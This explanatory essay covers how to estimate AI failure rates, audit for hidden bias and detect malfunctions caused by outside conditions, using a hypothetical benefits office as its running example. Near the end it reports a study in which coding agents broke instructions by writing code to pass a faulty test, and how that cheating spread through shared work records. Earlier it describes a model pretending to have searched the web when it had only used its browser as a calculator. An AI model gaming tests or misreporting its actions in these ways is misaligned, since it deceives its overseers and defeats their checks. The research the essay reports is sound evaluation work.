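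The office could use real cases instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with ChatGPT. The researchers took anonymised conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate measured after release. Replayed conversations were also much harder for a model to recognise as tests than ordinary evaluations were.

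The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real service, rather than to changes in what users asked. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The forecasts beat that assumption in eight of the eleven categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which is when developers most need a forecast.

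A replay of one million conversations will probably not reveal a failure that happens once in 10 million. The forecasts also apply only to conversations like those in the sample. The benefits office could run last month's applications through each new version of its system before switching over, but none of those applications will involve a benefit rule that takes effect next month.

### Estimating how many cases will be of an unseen type

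Good-Turing estimation, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is a way to estimate how often new types of case will appear, even without knowing what they are. If *f*₁ types appear exactly once in a sample of *n* cases, the probability that the next case belongs to an unseen type is about *f*₁/*n*.

Suppose the office sorts its 5,000 pilot applications into types by benefit, household, source of income and kind of document, and finds 150 that are the only one of their type. The estimated chance that the next application will be of a type absent from the pilot is 150/5,000, or 3%. If one application is removed from the pilot at random, the chance that none of the other 4,999 share its type is exactly 3%, because that is true only of the 150. The next application to arrive is in much the same position as the one removed. At that rate, about 6,000 of the 200,000 applications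 in a year would be of a type absent from the pilot.

The method assumes that each application is an independent draw from the same population. The short pilot may have missed types of application that arrive only in winter or at the end of the school year, in which case 3% is too low.

Even if the assumption holds, the guaranteed margin of error is wide. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound by McAllester and Ortiz that applies however common or rare the types are. The bound is 1/*n* + 2.42 × √(ln(4/*γ*)/*n*), where *γ* is the accepted chance of being wrong. For 5,000 applications and a 5% chance of being wrong, the margin is about seven percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to about 10%. The error is often much smaller than this worst case. In simulations with 100 types, *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) found that the estimate stayed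 close to the true unseen share and varied less as the sample grew.

The system may handle most of the 6,000 applications of unseen types correctly, but if failures are concentrated there, its overall accuracy can hide them. Suppose it gives the right recommendation for 99% of applications of familiar types and 70% of those of unseen types. Its overall accuracy would be about 98%, but the 3% of applications that are of unseen types would account for 1,800 of the 3,740 wrong recommendations, or almost half.

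*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea from unseen types to types with too few examples. It measures the share of cases that belong to types with fewer than a chosen number of examples. With a minimum of five, the paper reports about 95% for each of two datasets, one from wearable movement sensors and one from hospital admissions. That figure includes types with one to four examples as well as unseen types, and Pal and colleagues calculated it from the observed frequencies rather than with the Good-Turing formula.

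The datasets were also small, with 1,674 short recordings of movement and 275 admissions. Pal and colleagues sorted the admissions by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code, so few diagnoses could reach five cases. In another set of movement data, they first sorted the recordings by activity, such as walking, and then also by the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement. This raised both the number of types, from 14 to 78, and the share with too few examples. Because the result depends so heavily on how finely researchers divide the cases, the matching 95% figures are weak evidence of a general problem, though Pal and colleagues take them as a sign of one.

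The benefits office must also choose how finely to sort its applications. If it sorts them only by benefit, every type may be familiar and the estimate will be zero. If it also sorts them by employer, postcode and date of birth, almost every application will be unique and the estimate will approach 100%. The office should choose the categories before counting, using features that could plausibly change the recommendation, and also report the estimates for a coarser and a finer division. Ecologists use related methods to estimate how many species a survey missed, and these can also help estimate how many incidents nobody reported.

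### Combining proof with sampling

For very serious failures, even one in 100,000 may be too many. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying an AI system only if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than a limit set publicly in advance. It compares this limit to aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate of at most one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure, which is as many applications as the benefits office would receive in 15,000 years.

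Mathematical proof can reduce the number of test runs needed. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) use software that analyzes a program's code to prove that it behaves correctly for whole ranges of input, and then sample only from the rest. If the unproved part makes up a share *w* of real inputs and the target failure rate is *τ*, they need about 3*w*/*τ* runs from that part without a failure. With a target of one in a billion, proof that covers all but a thousandth of inputs reduces the runs needed from three billion to three million, and proof that covers all but a millionth reduces them to 3,000.

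One of Ray and Thakkar's examples is a small safety monitor that can fail only when its input is 50 or more, which happens in 0.57% of cases, or about one in 176. A single automated proof rules out failure for all smaller inputs, so random sampling would waste most of its runs on them. By sampling only inputs of 50 or more, they learn 176 times as much from each run.

Their method requires knowing how often each input occurs in real use, and their software handles only fairly simple, deterministic programs that work with whole numbers. They could evaluate 126 of the 601 programs in a public collection, and they obtained an exact failure rate for 59 of those 126. The software could not handle anything like a language model that reads scanned letters.

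The method could still help with a system that is only partly a language model. Suppose 90% of applicants use a structured online form, which the benefits system processes with fixed rules. If the company proved that the rules never wrongly refuse anyone, the office would need to sample only from the other 10%. To show that there are at most 20 wrongful refusals a year, it would need 3,000 clean tests from that group instead of 30,000 from all applications. But the proof would show only that the program follows its specification, so the program could still wrongly refuse people if the company misunderstood the law when it wrote the specification.

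### Failures nobody has defined

Evaluators have to define a failure before they can count or forecast it. The benefits office counted wrongful refusals, but not cases where the system marked someone with a clear right to the benefit "check" and the person then waited weeks for their money. If 60 of the 3,000 test files were cases like this, the rate would be 2%, or 4,000 people a year, and the test report would still correctly record no wrongful refusals. Testing more files would have tightened the bound on refusals without revealing the delays.

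Good-Turing estimation comes closest to measuring the unknown, but it counts only new combinations of features that the office chose to record. If the system treats applicants differently because of their writing style, and the office didn't record it, the estimate does not include that difference.

Searching outputs without a fixed list of failures can help find unexpected ones. Williams and colleagues had an automated system search replayed conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. In a test on past data, it found calculator hacking, which had first appeared with GPT-5.1. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. A harm that is rare, or that looks like normal service in each case, would be much harder to find.

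The office can keep every test file together with the system's recommendation and the version that produced it. If an advice centre later reports a kind of harm that nobody had defined, staff can search the old results and make a first estimate of its rate without running a new test.

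## Searching for biases nobody thought to test for

Keeping old test results helps the benefits office only after someone reports a harm, and a biased system can run for years before that happens. Even if the testers compared error rates by sex and age and found no real difference, the system may still treat some applicants worse than others, because a fairness test can miss a bias in several ways.

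### When the test measures the wrong outcome

American hospitals used software to choose patients for a programme of extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of one large hospital. Patients in the top 3% of scores entered the programme automatically. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care without using race, and the hospital treated that cost as a measure of need.

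The scores were fair as predictions of cost. Black patients at the median score went on to cost $5,147 a year, and White patients $4,995. But at the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of illnesses, probably because they had less access to care and less trust in it. An accurate prediction of their costs therefore understated how ill they were. In a simulation by Obermeyer and colleagues, replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it raised the Black share of automatic entrants from 17.7% to 46.5%.

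They also trained new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic illness. Doctors had a say in who joined the programme but corrected little of this disparity. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled patients by their scores alone.

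The benefits office also uses a stand-in outcome, the decision that experienced staff judged right for each of the 3,000 old files. If those staff tended to refuse people without a tenancy agreement, even though the law accepts other evidence, the test counted the system's refusals of such people as correct. To check for this, the office could ask a lawyer to decide a sample of the files from scratch, using the original documents. It could also look at appeal rulings, though these cover only people who appealed.

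### Groups that nobody tabulated

A system can also pass every test for bias on single traits and still be biased against people with a particular combination of them. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population split evenly by race and by sex, and a system that approves only black men and white women. It approves half of all men, women, black people and white people, but no black women. Kearns and colleagues found similar but less extreme violations when they applied standard methods to real data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a follow-up study in 2019 found that common techniques for making models fair often equalised treatment on single traits but left substantial gaps between groups defined by combinations of traits.

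The office has too few test files to check every combination of characteristics. Two sexes, five age bands, eight regions of origin, two disability states and four household types make 2 × 5 × 8 × 2 × 4 = 640 subgroups. With 3,000 test files, each subgroup has an average of 4.7, enough to reveal only the most common errors.

A standard formula gives the number of files needed per group to tell an error rate *p*₁ from an error rate *p*₂:

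*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 2% and 4%, *n* is about 1,140. The office's 3,000 files are enough to compare men with women (roughly 1,500 each) but not five age bands (600 each). Covering all 640 subgroups would take about 730,000 files, or more than three and a half years of applications, even if every subgroup were equally large.

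### Dialect and AI-written text

Fairness tests usually start from the traits that equality law protects, such as sex, ethnicity and disability, but language models also react to traits that are seldom on that list. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann et al., 2024) reported the first evidence that language models judge people by dialect. The models associated African American English with negative traits even when nobody mentioned race, and this affected their decisions about the speakers. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found similar effects in German, mostly moderate to large, although the models rated dialect speakers as friendlier.

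Language models can also favor résumés based on a newer trait, the tool an applicant uses to write. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) used 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common to test whether language models preferred versions the models had written. The models preferred their own versions 67–82% of the time.

Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, studied what happens when every applicant uses AI. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of the same models gave the letters a total of 414,000 scores. The scoring models largely favored the same writing models, and they consistently gave lower scores to letters by two small models that anyone can run on a laptop for free. On a ten-point scale, the most favored writing model had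 an average advantage of 0.45 points when the scorer was given only the letter, and 0.12 when it was also given the CV. In the worst pairing of models, about two of 25 strong candidates lost their place to weaker ones because of the tool they had used.

The effect is modest, and Pagan and colleagues attribute most of it to how readable a letter is and how closely it matches the job advertisement. But it could matter at the benefits office if one advice centre pays for a good writing tool and another does not. The application form does not record which tool an applicant used, so the office could not find this bias by sorting its results.

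### Fair in the test, unfair in the pilot

Amsterdam tested for bias more thoroughly than most cities. Its model, Smart Check, scored welfare applications to decide which ones staff should investigate, using 15 characteristics that did not include sex, nationality or age. In *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports describes how the first version wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city changed how much past cases from each group counted in training, and the gap almost vanished.

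In a live pilot in 2023, the corrected model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, the reverse of the original problem. The city stopped the pilot that November.

Some of this may be due to chance. The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprinted newspaper and magazine investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The pilot cases also differed from the training cases, a problem known as distribution shift. Past investigators had judged more than half of the training cases worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. This difference helps explain why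 the model flagged too many applicants, but not why the bias changed direction.

The benefits office should treat a fairness result from the supplier's other customers, or from its own archive, as a prediction and check it on live applications. It should also measure bias in the old process before replacing it, so that it can tell whether the model is better or worse than the people it is meant to replace. Amsterdam did this and found that its caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

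### One model, four measures of fairness

Whether a model counts as biased also depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports calculated four for Amsterdam's original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
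| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on every measure except the share of flags that were wrong, which was higher for Dutch applicants.

Such conflicts come from arithmetic as much as from bad design. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people in group A need investigating, and 400 of 1,000 in group B. In each group, a model finds 80% of these people, and one in five of its flags is wrong. It then flags 600 people in A, 120 of them wrongly, and 400 in B, 80 of them wrongly. But 400 people in A needed no investigation, compared with 600 in B, so the model has flagged 30% of those people in A and 13% in B. Unless a model is perfect or the groups have the same underlying rate, somebody has to choose which of these rates will differ between the groups.

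Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged. Correcting the model for nationality widened the gap between groups in the share of flags that were wrong, and made the model less fair to full-time parents.

The benefits office should choose its main measure before it sees any results, or it may be tempted to pick the one that looks best. For wrongful refusals, the most natural choice is the share of eligible people who are refused, because they lose money. That choice is a judgement about whose harm counts, and applicants may reasonably dispute it. Publishing the other measures as well would give them figures to use in their arguments.

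### Changing one trait in matched files

The most direct way to search for a bias is to copy a file, change one trait, and compare what the system recommends for the two versions. Because everything else is the same, a consistent difference across many pairs must come from the change. Testers don't need records of applicants' real ethnicity or disability, which many offices do not hold. They can also make as many files as they need for small groups, which have few real ones.

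Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested for gender bias using 617 descriptions of older people's care needs from a London local authority. A language model produced a male and a female version of each description, and four models then summarised them. Summaries by Meta's Llama 3 showed no differences by sex. Those by Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly and more often understated women's needs, which could affect who receives care. Both models date from 2024, so the findings are weak evidence about current ones, but any council could repeat the method.

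The study also shows that matched files can mislead. Rickman had to leave out records of domestic violence and records that would make no sense with the sex changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and sex may matter most in those cases. Rickman also had to drop one of the three tools considered for measuring the tone of a text, because it gave different scores to the male and female versions of the same original record.

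Kusner and Loftus (2020) warn in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that experiments that change names can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of it are as easy to change as a name. Changing a Dutch name to a Turkish one in a benefits file would not reproduce the gaps in employment history that discrimination by employers may have caused.

Testers also have to present files the way the system will receive them in use. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English. Three models from 2024 rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence and rudeness. They rated the African American English versions worse, and the gap grew when they rated both versions side by side. Extra training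 narrowed the gap on some traits when the models rated tweets one at a time, but the improvement did not consistently carry over to side-by-side comparisons. If the benefits office used its system to rank applications by urgency, testing one file at a time could make the system look fairer than it is.

### Searching for the worst-treated subgroup

If the office does have data on applicants' traits, it can use an algorithm to choose which combinations to examine. In the method of Kearns and colleagues, an auditor takes everyone the system should not have flagged, marks those it did flag, and trains a second, simple model to predict these errors from protected traits. The people for whom this model predicts the most errors are the candidate subgroup.

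Kearns and colleagues proved that even checking for such a subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case, so no fast method can be relied on to find it every time. Ordinary learning methods may still do well in practice. The researchers used simple regression to search data on American communities with 18 protected attributes, and they found unfairly treated subgroups and trained fairer models.

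Their measure multiplies the size of a gap by the subgroup's share of the population, so a 20-point gap for 0.5% of applicants counts the same as a one-point gap for 10%. This stops the search from prioritizing tiny groups because of a few unlucky results, but it can rank people with rare disabilities far down the list. The office should also look at the unweighted gaps.

Any wide search produces false alarms. Even if the system treated everyone alike, testing all 640 subgroups at the 5% level would make about 32 look unfairly treated. The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. That would raise the number of files needed per group from 1,140 to about 3,300. Rickman used the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings and so misses fewer real differences.

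For an office with 3,000 files, searching one half for subgroups and then using the other half to check only the few that looked worst is more practical. If the second half has too few people from a subgroup, staff can collect new files or create matched ones. The subgroups must also be simple to describe. Otherwise, as Kearns and colleagues point out, anyone can accuse an imperfect system of being unfair to the group of people it got wrong.

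### Having a language model propose the biases

A subgroup search cannot find a bias related to a trait that nobody recorded. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated thinking up traits to test. Their program shows a language model 30 files from a task and asks which traits might influence a decision. For each trait, it writes two versions of many files, one with the trait emphasised and one with it removed, and submits both to the model under test.

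The program then counts the files whose decision flipped. If the attribute has no effect, flips in its favour should be about as common as flips against it. The program corrects for the number of attributes it tests. It discards any attribute that the model cited as a reason in more than 30% of the flipped cases, because the aim is to find influences the model does not mention.

Arcuschin and colleagues tried this on seven models, using 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 approved loans 3.5 and 4.8 percentage points more often when the applicant seemed proficient in English, and 3.3 and 4.4 points more often when the application had a formal tone. The program also detected biases in favour of women and ethnic minority applicants, which testers would have missed if they had looked only for discrimination against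 those groups.

If 20,000 of the benefits office's applicants each year wrote in less fluent language, a 3.5-percentage-point gap would change the recommendation for about 700 of them.

To find out how much the program misses, Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain attributes. The program detected 34 of 40 such biases. This is encouraging, but it measures how well the program tests attributes that have already been proposed, and no program can test one that the proposing model leaves out. The altered files are another weakness, since a quality check threw out 42% of the proposed attributes for problems such as changing more than the intended detail. Some of the influences the program finds may also be legitimate, so a person still has to decide whether, for example, a preference for formal writing is unfair in a decision about loans or benefits.

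Searches can also be adapted to one model's weaknesses. *DeepBias* (2026) did this for models that interpret images, using one AI agent to propose test questions and another to probe further wherever a model did badly. This probing lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 35.8 percentage points when the proposing agent had been trained on each model's weak spots, and by 20.5 points when it had not. Because the agents looked for questions the models would get wrong, these figures don't measure how often the models err in ordinary use.

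The reasons a system gives do not always reveal its biases. In one of Arcuschin and colleagues' examples, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 received two loan applications with identical finances and one differing sentence about religion. It called the applicant's debts too high in one case and acceptable in the other, and never cited religion. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the reasoning was only loosely related to bias in the answers, with correlations mostly below 0.6. Three researchers read 257 chains of reasoning for *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) and found that many biased answers came without any openly biased statement.

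A caseworker who reads a sensible explanation for a refusal therefore has little protection against this kind of bias, because the caseworker sees only one file and the bias shows only in comparison with another.

### Complaints and outside audits

Applicants and their advisers may notice problems that no tester would think to look for. Complaints are poor evidence of how common a problem is, because people who know their rights complain more, and someone who waits three weeks for a payment may not know that others waited only one. But testers can use even a single complaint to choose which trait to change in the next set of matched files. The office can ask advice centres for such cases every month instead of waiting for formal appeals.

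Outside auditors can test for biases that an agency's own analysis left out. Lighthouse Reports found that Amsterdam's Smart Check was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children. After publication, the city told the journalists that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) examines state risk profiling in nine countries, a wider range than any single agency's audit would cover.

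Data protection law did not allow Amsterdam to hand over individual records, so the journalists designed the tests and the city ran them. The city returned only totals of right and wrong flags for eight characteristics, such as sex, citizenship and parenthood. Other public bodies could copy this arrangement. Its weaknesses are that the journalists had to trust the city's figures and that the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

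Separate totals for sex and for citizenship also cannot show how the model treated migrant women. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned of this problem before the pilot, according to the Pulitzer Center. An office that shares totals with auditors should include totals for the combinations that advice centres worry about, if the groups are large enough that nobody can identify individuals.

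An audit may change nothing if nobody has to act on it. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) notes that audits do not necessarily lead to accountability. Before launch, the benefits office should decide who will respond to an auditor's findings, by what date, and who can switch the system off. In Amsterdam, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, had that power. He ended the pilot although some of the project's staff wanted another year to improve the model.

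## Finding malfunctions set off by outside conditions

Amsterdam's model flagged too many applicants in its pilot, partly because of distribution shift, which means that the applicants differed from the cases it was trained on. A system that hasn't changed since it passed its tests can also fail because of changes in the computers that run it or in the people and software around it.

### When the cases change

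Often only the mix of cases changes. Suppose the benefits system makes a wrong recommendation for 1% of clean scans and 6% of phone photos. If photos make up 10% of files, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5%. If a new phone app raises their share to 60%, the rate becomes 4%, and wrong recommendations rise from 3,000 a year to 8,000.

A shift in outside conditions can also change which decision is correct. If parliament raises the income limit, a file identical to one that staff rightly refused last year should now be approved. A system that learned from old decisions may keep recommending refusal, and nothing in the file would look unusual.

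Covid-19 changed the mix of patients in American hospitals within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts from a widely used program that looks for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Three weeks before their first Covid-19 cases, the hospitals together had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after, the number of patients had fallen by 35% to 6,634, and daily alerts had risen by 43% to 1,363.

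Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but that explains only part of the change. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be 14%, and the hospitals recorded 21%. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been false alarms or correct warnings about very ill people. Whether or not the alerts were correct, nurses at the University of Michigan complained that there were too many, and the university paused them in April 2020. A test of accuracy alone would not have predicted this, because it does not measure the work that a system's output creates.

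### Models that test alike and behave differently

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that two models trained in the same way on the same data often fail in different ways when conditions change. Many different internal rules can fit the training cases equally well, and which one a model learns may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers used at the start of training. Ordinary tests cannot distinguish these models, because the test cases resemble the training cases.

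For example, nearly all eligible applicants in the benefits office's archive might have used a form with a printed stamp in the corner. One version of the system might rely on the applicant's income and another partly on the stamp. Both would pass the same test, but the second would start making errors if the office dropped the stamp.

D'Amour and colleagues trained one image-recognition model 50 times, changing only the random starting values. On ordinary test images, the versions averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A version's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on damaged ones. Similarly, the performance of ten versions of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on photos from a type of camera not used in training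 than on the standard test.

These models are far older and smaller than current ones, so the numbers do not carry over, but a buyer still faces the same problem. If the software company retrains the benefits system on the same data and gets the same score, the office has no evidence that the new version handles blurred photos as the old one did.

D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test. Two of them, comparing results between groups and changing one detail in matched files, are also ways to search for bias. The third runs the system on data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as pictures from another camera. The office could photograph 300 of its test files with cheap phones in poor light and run every new version of the system on the photographs.

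### When the machines underneath change

A model can also give worse answers because of the computers and software that run it. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reported that three infrastructure faults had been causing its Claude models to give some users poor answers since early August.

The first malfunction began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how servers shared the traffic, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. The harm was uneven because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one go there too.

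A wrong setting on 25 August caused the second fault, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third fault appeared after engineers removed a workaround. They had added it in December 2024 because some chips occasionally dropped the most likely next word, and they took it out in late August after rewriting the code and believing they had removed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely words. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

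Anthropic's evaluations missed these malfunctions partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so the scores did not reflect the problems users noticed. The scores were also noisy. Users had complained since early August, but their complaints differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish a working installation from a broken one, and it said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service.

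If a similar fault sent 0.8% of the benefits office's applications to the wrong server, it would affect 1,600 a year. The office's clean result on 3,000 files would be no evidence against it, because the fault would have started after the test.

### When systems affect one another

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis are designed to treat dark lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early days and had not yet adapted them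 to the size of its fleet.

In a filing to the California regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The first hours went well. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above normal, and at 5:55 the company suspended its service. It logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, some of which had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo counted stops, and one car could stop several times.

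SFCTA's account of a public hearing in March 2026 lists at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a Waymo car. The company's cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo's phone line for emergency services was overloaded. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the line 31 times and emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

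A test of one car at one dark traffic light would probably have gone well, since the cars successfully handled such lights thousands of times that day. The failure came from too many requests for the number of people answering them. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, called it an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that such a jam is hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent.

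AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little human direction, can also change how other agents behave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one automatic test was faulty and rejected correct code. Agents could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test, but the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. When agents worked alone, 7% broke this rule, compared with 94% when they shared a record of their work and saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. When the shared record contained only honest work, 4% broke the rule.

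Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest agent helped more. In one experiment, it cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. Models also differed widely. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58% for agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

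Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems, so the results do not show how often such behaviour would start or spread in other work. But they show that testing one agent alone can be badly misleading. If the benefits system used several agents that read each other's notes, the company should test them together and include forbidden shortcuts in some of the notes. It could also limit how long agents keep what they have read. In the experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record and 39% of fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes.

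### Whether such accidents are avoidable

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) applies this argument to AI. In Perrow's theory, a system is complex if its parts interact in ways that operators cannot fully see or understand, so they have to guess what is happening from the system's overall behaviour. It is tightly coupled if there is no slack between its parts, so trouble in one immediately affects the next. In a system with both properties, small faults can combine and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called the result a "normal accident" because it follows from how the system is built.

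Maas argues that AI may be even more prone to such accidents than nuclear power, because many models are opaque and act very fast. Operators may also fail to recognise a near miss and so learn nothing from it. Safety devices can add to the risk, because each one is another part that may fail or react unexpectedly. For example, Waymo added confirmation requests to prevent a car from crossing at the wrong moment, but they made hundreds of cars depend on one queue.

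Maas makes an exception for decisions that people carry out slowly, such as prison sentences, because somebody has time to notice a mistake. The benefits office fits this exception as long as its caseworkers have time to read the files, which they would not have with a long backlog. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to a particular AI system has to explain which of its parts interact and how, since calling the system complex does not identify any hazard.

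Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" reply that some organisations run dangerous, complicated systems for long periods without disaster. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) gives nuclear power plants and air traffic control centres as examples, and lists habits such organisations share: constant attention to possible failure, reluctance to accept simple explanations, and a commitment to resilience.

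Nuclear power is thus an example for both sides. Accident records are unlikely to settle the dispute, because catastrophes are so rare that a clean record may reflect either skill or luck. By the rule of three, 100 independent plant-years without an accident are still compatible with a rate of about one accident every 33 plant-years. The benefits office can use advice from both sides by leaving slack in its process, as Perrow's theory suggests, and investigating odd results that did no harm, as reliable organisations do.

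Investigators should be careful not to blame AI for every failure. In November 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported a string of failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. Many people connected them with AI. The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them.

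Roda writes in *When nobody checks the work* that nobody has linked the Microsoft or FAA failures to AI. Microsoft's early explanation was that an upgrade had introduced a fault that stayed dormant until a later network change exposed it. At the FAA, a contractor was replacing copper lines with fibre when a router began to flood others with traffic, and the agency stopped all departures for more than four hours. The FAA's backup ran on the same network. The agency had expanded an AI planning system nationwide three days earlier, but officials did not connect the expansion to the failure, and timing alone is weak evidence.

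AI may still contribute to outages indirectly. Grantham-Philips and colleagues note that organisations are rushing to patch weaknesses found by AI tools, which can cause new glitches. They describe this as a general risk and do not trace any of these outages to it.

### Listing outside conditions and how often they occur

To search for malfunctions of this kind, the benefits office first needs a list of the outside conditions its system depends on. Staff can follow one application from upload to payment and write down what each step relies on: the form, the phone or scanner, the language model, the company's servers, the pension register, the benefit rules, the fraud unit's software, and the caseworkers' hours. For each item, they note who can change it and whether that person would tell the office about a change.

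Such a list will be incomplete. The office could hardly have thought to include the number of requests a chip processes at once, which helped trigger Anthropic's third fault. A broader entry, such as "any change to the company's servers", would at least prompt staff to rerun a fixed set of files after each change. Staff also need to hear about the changes, so the contract should require the company to report them.

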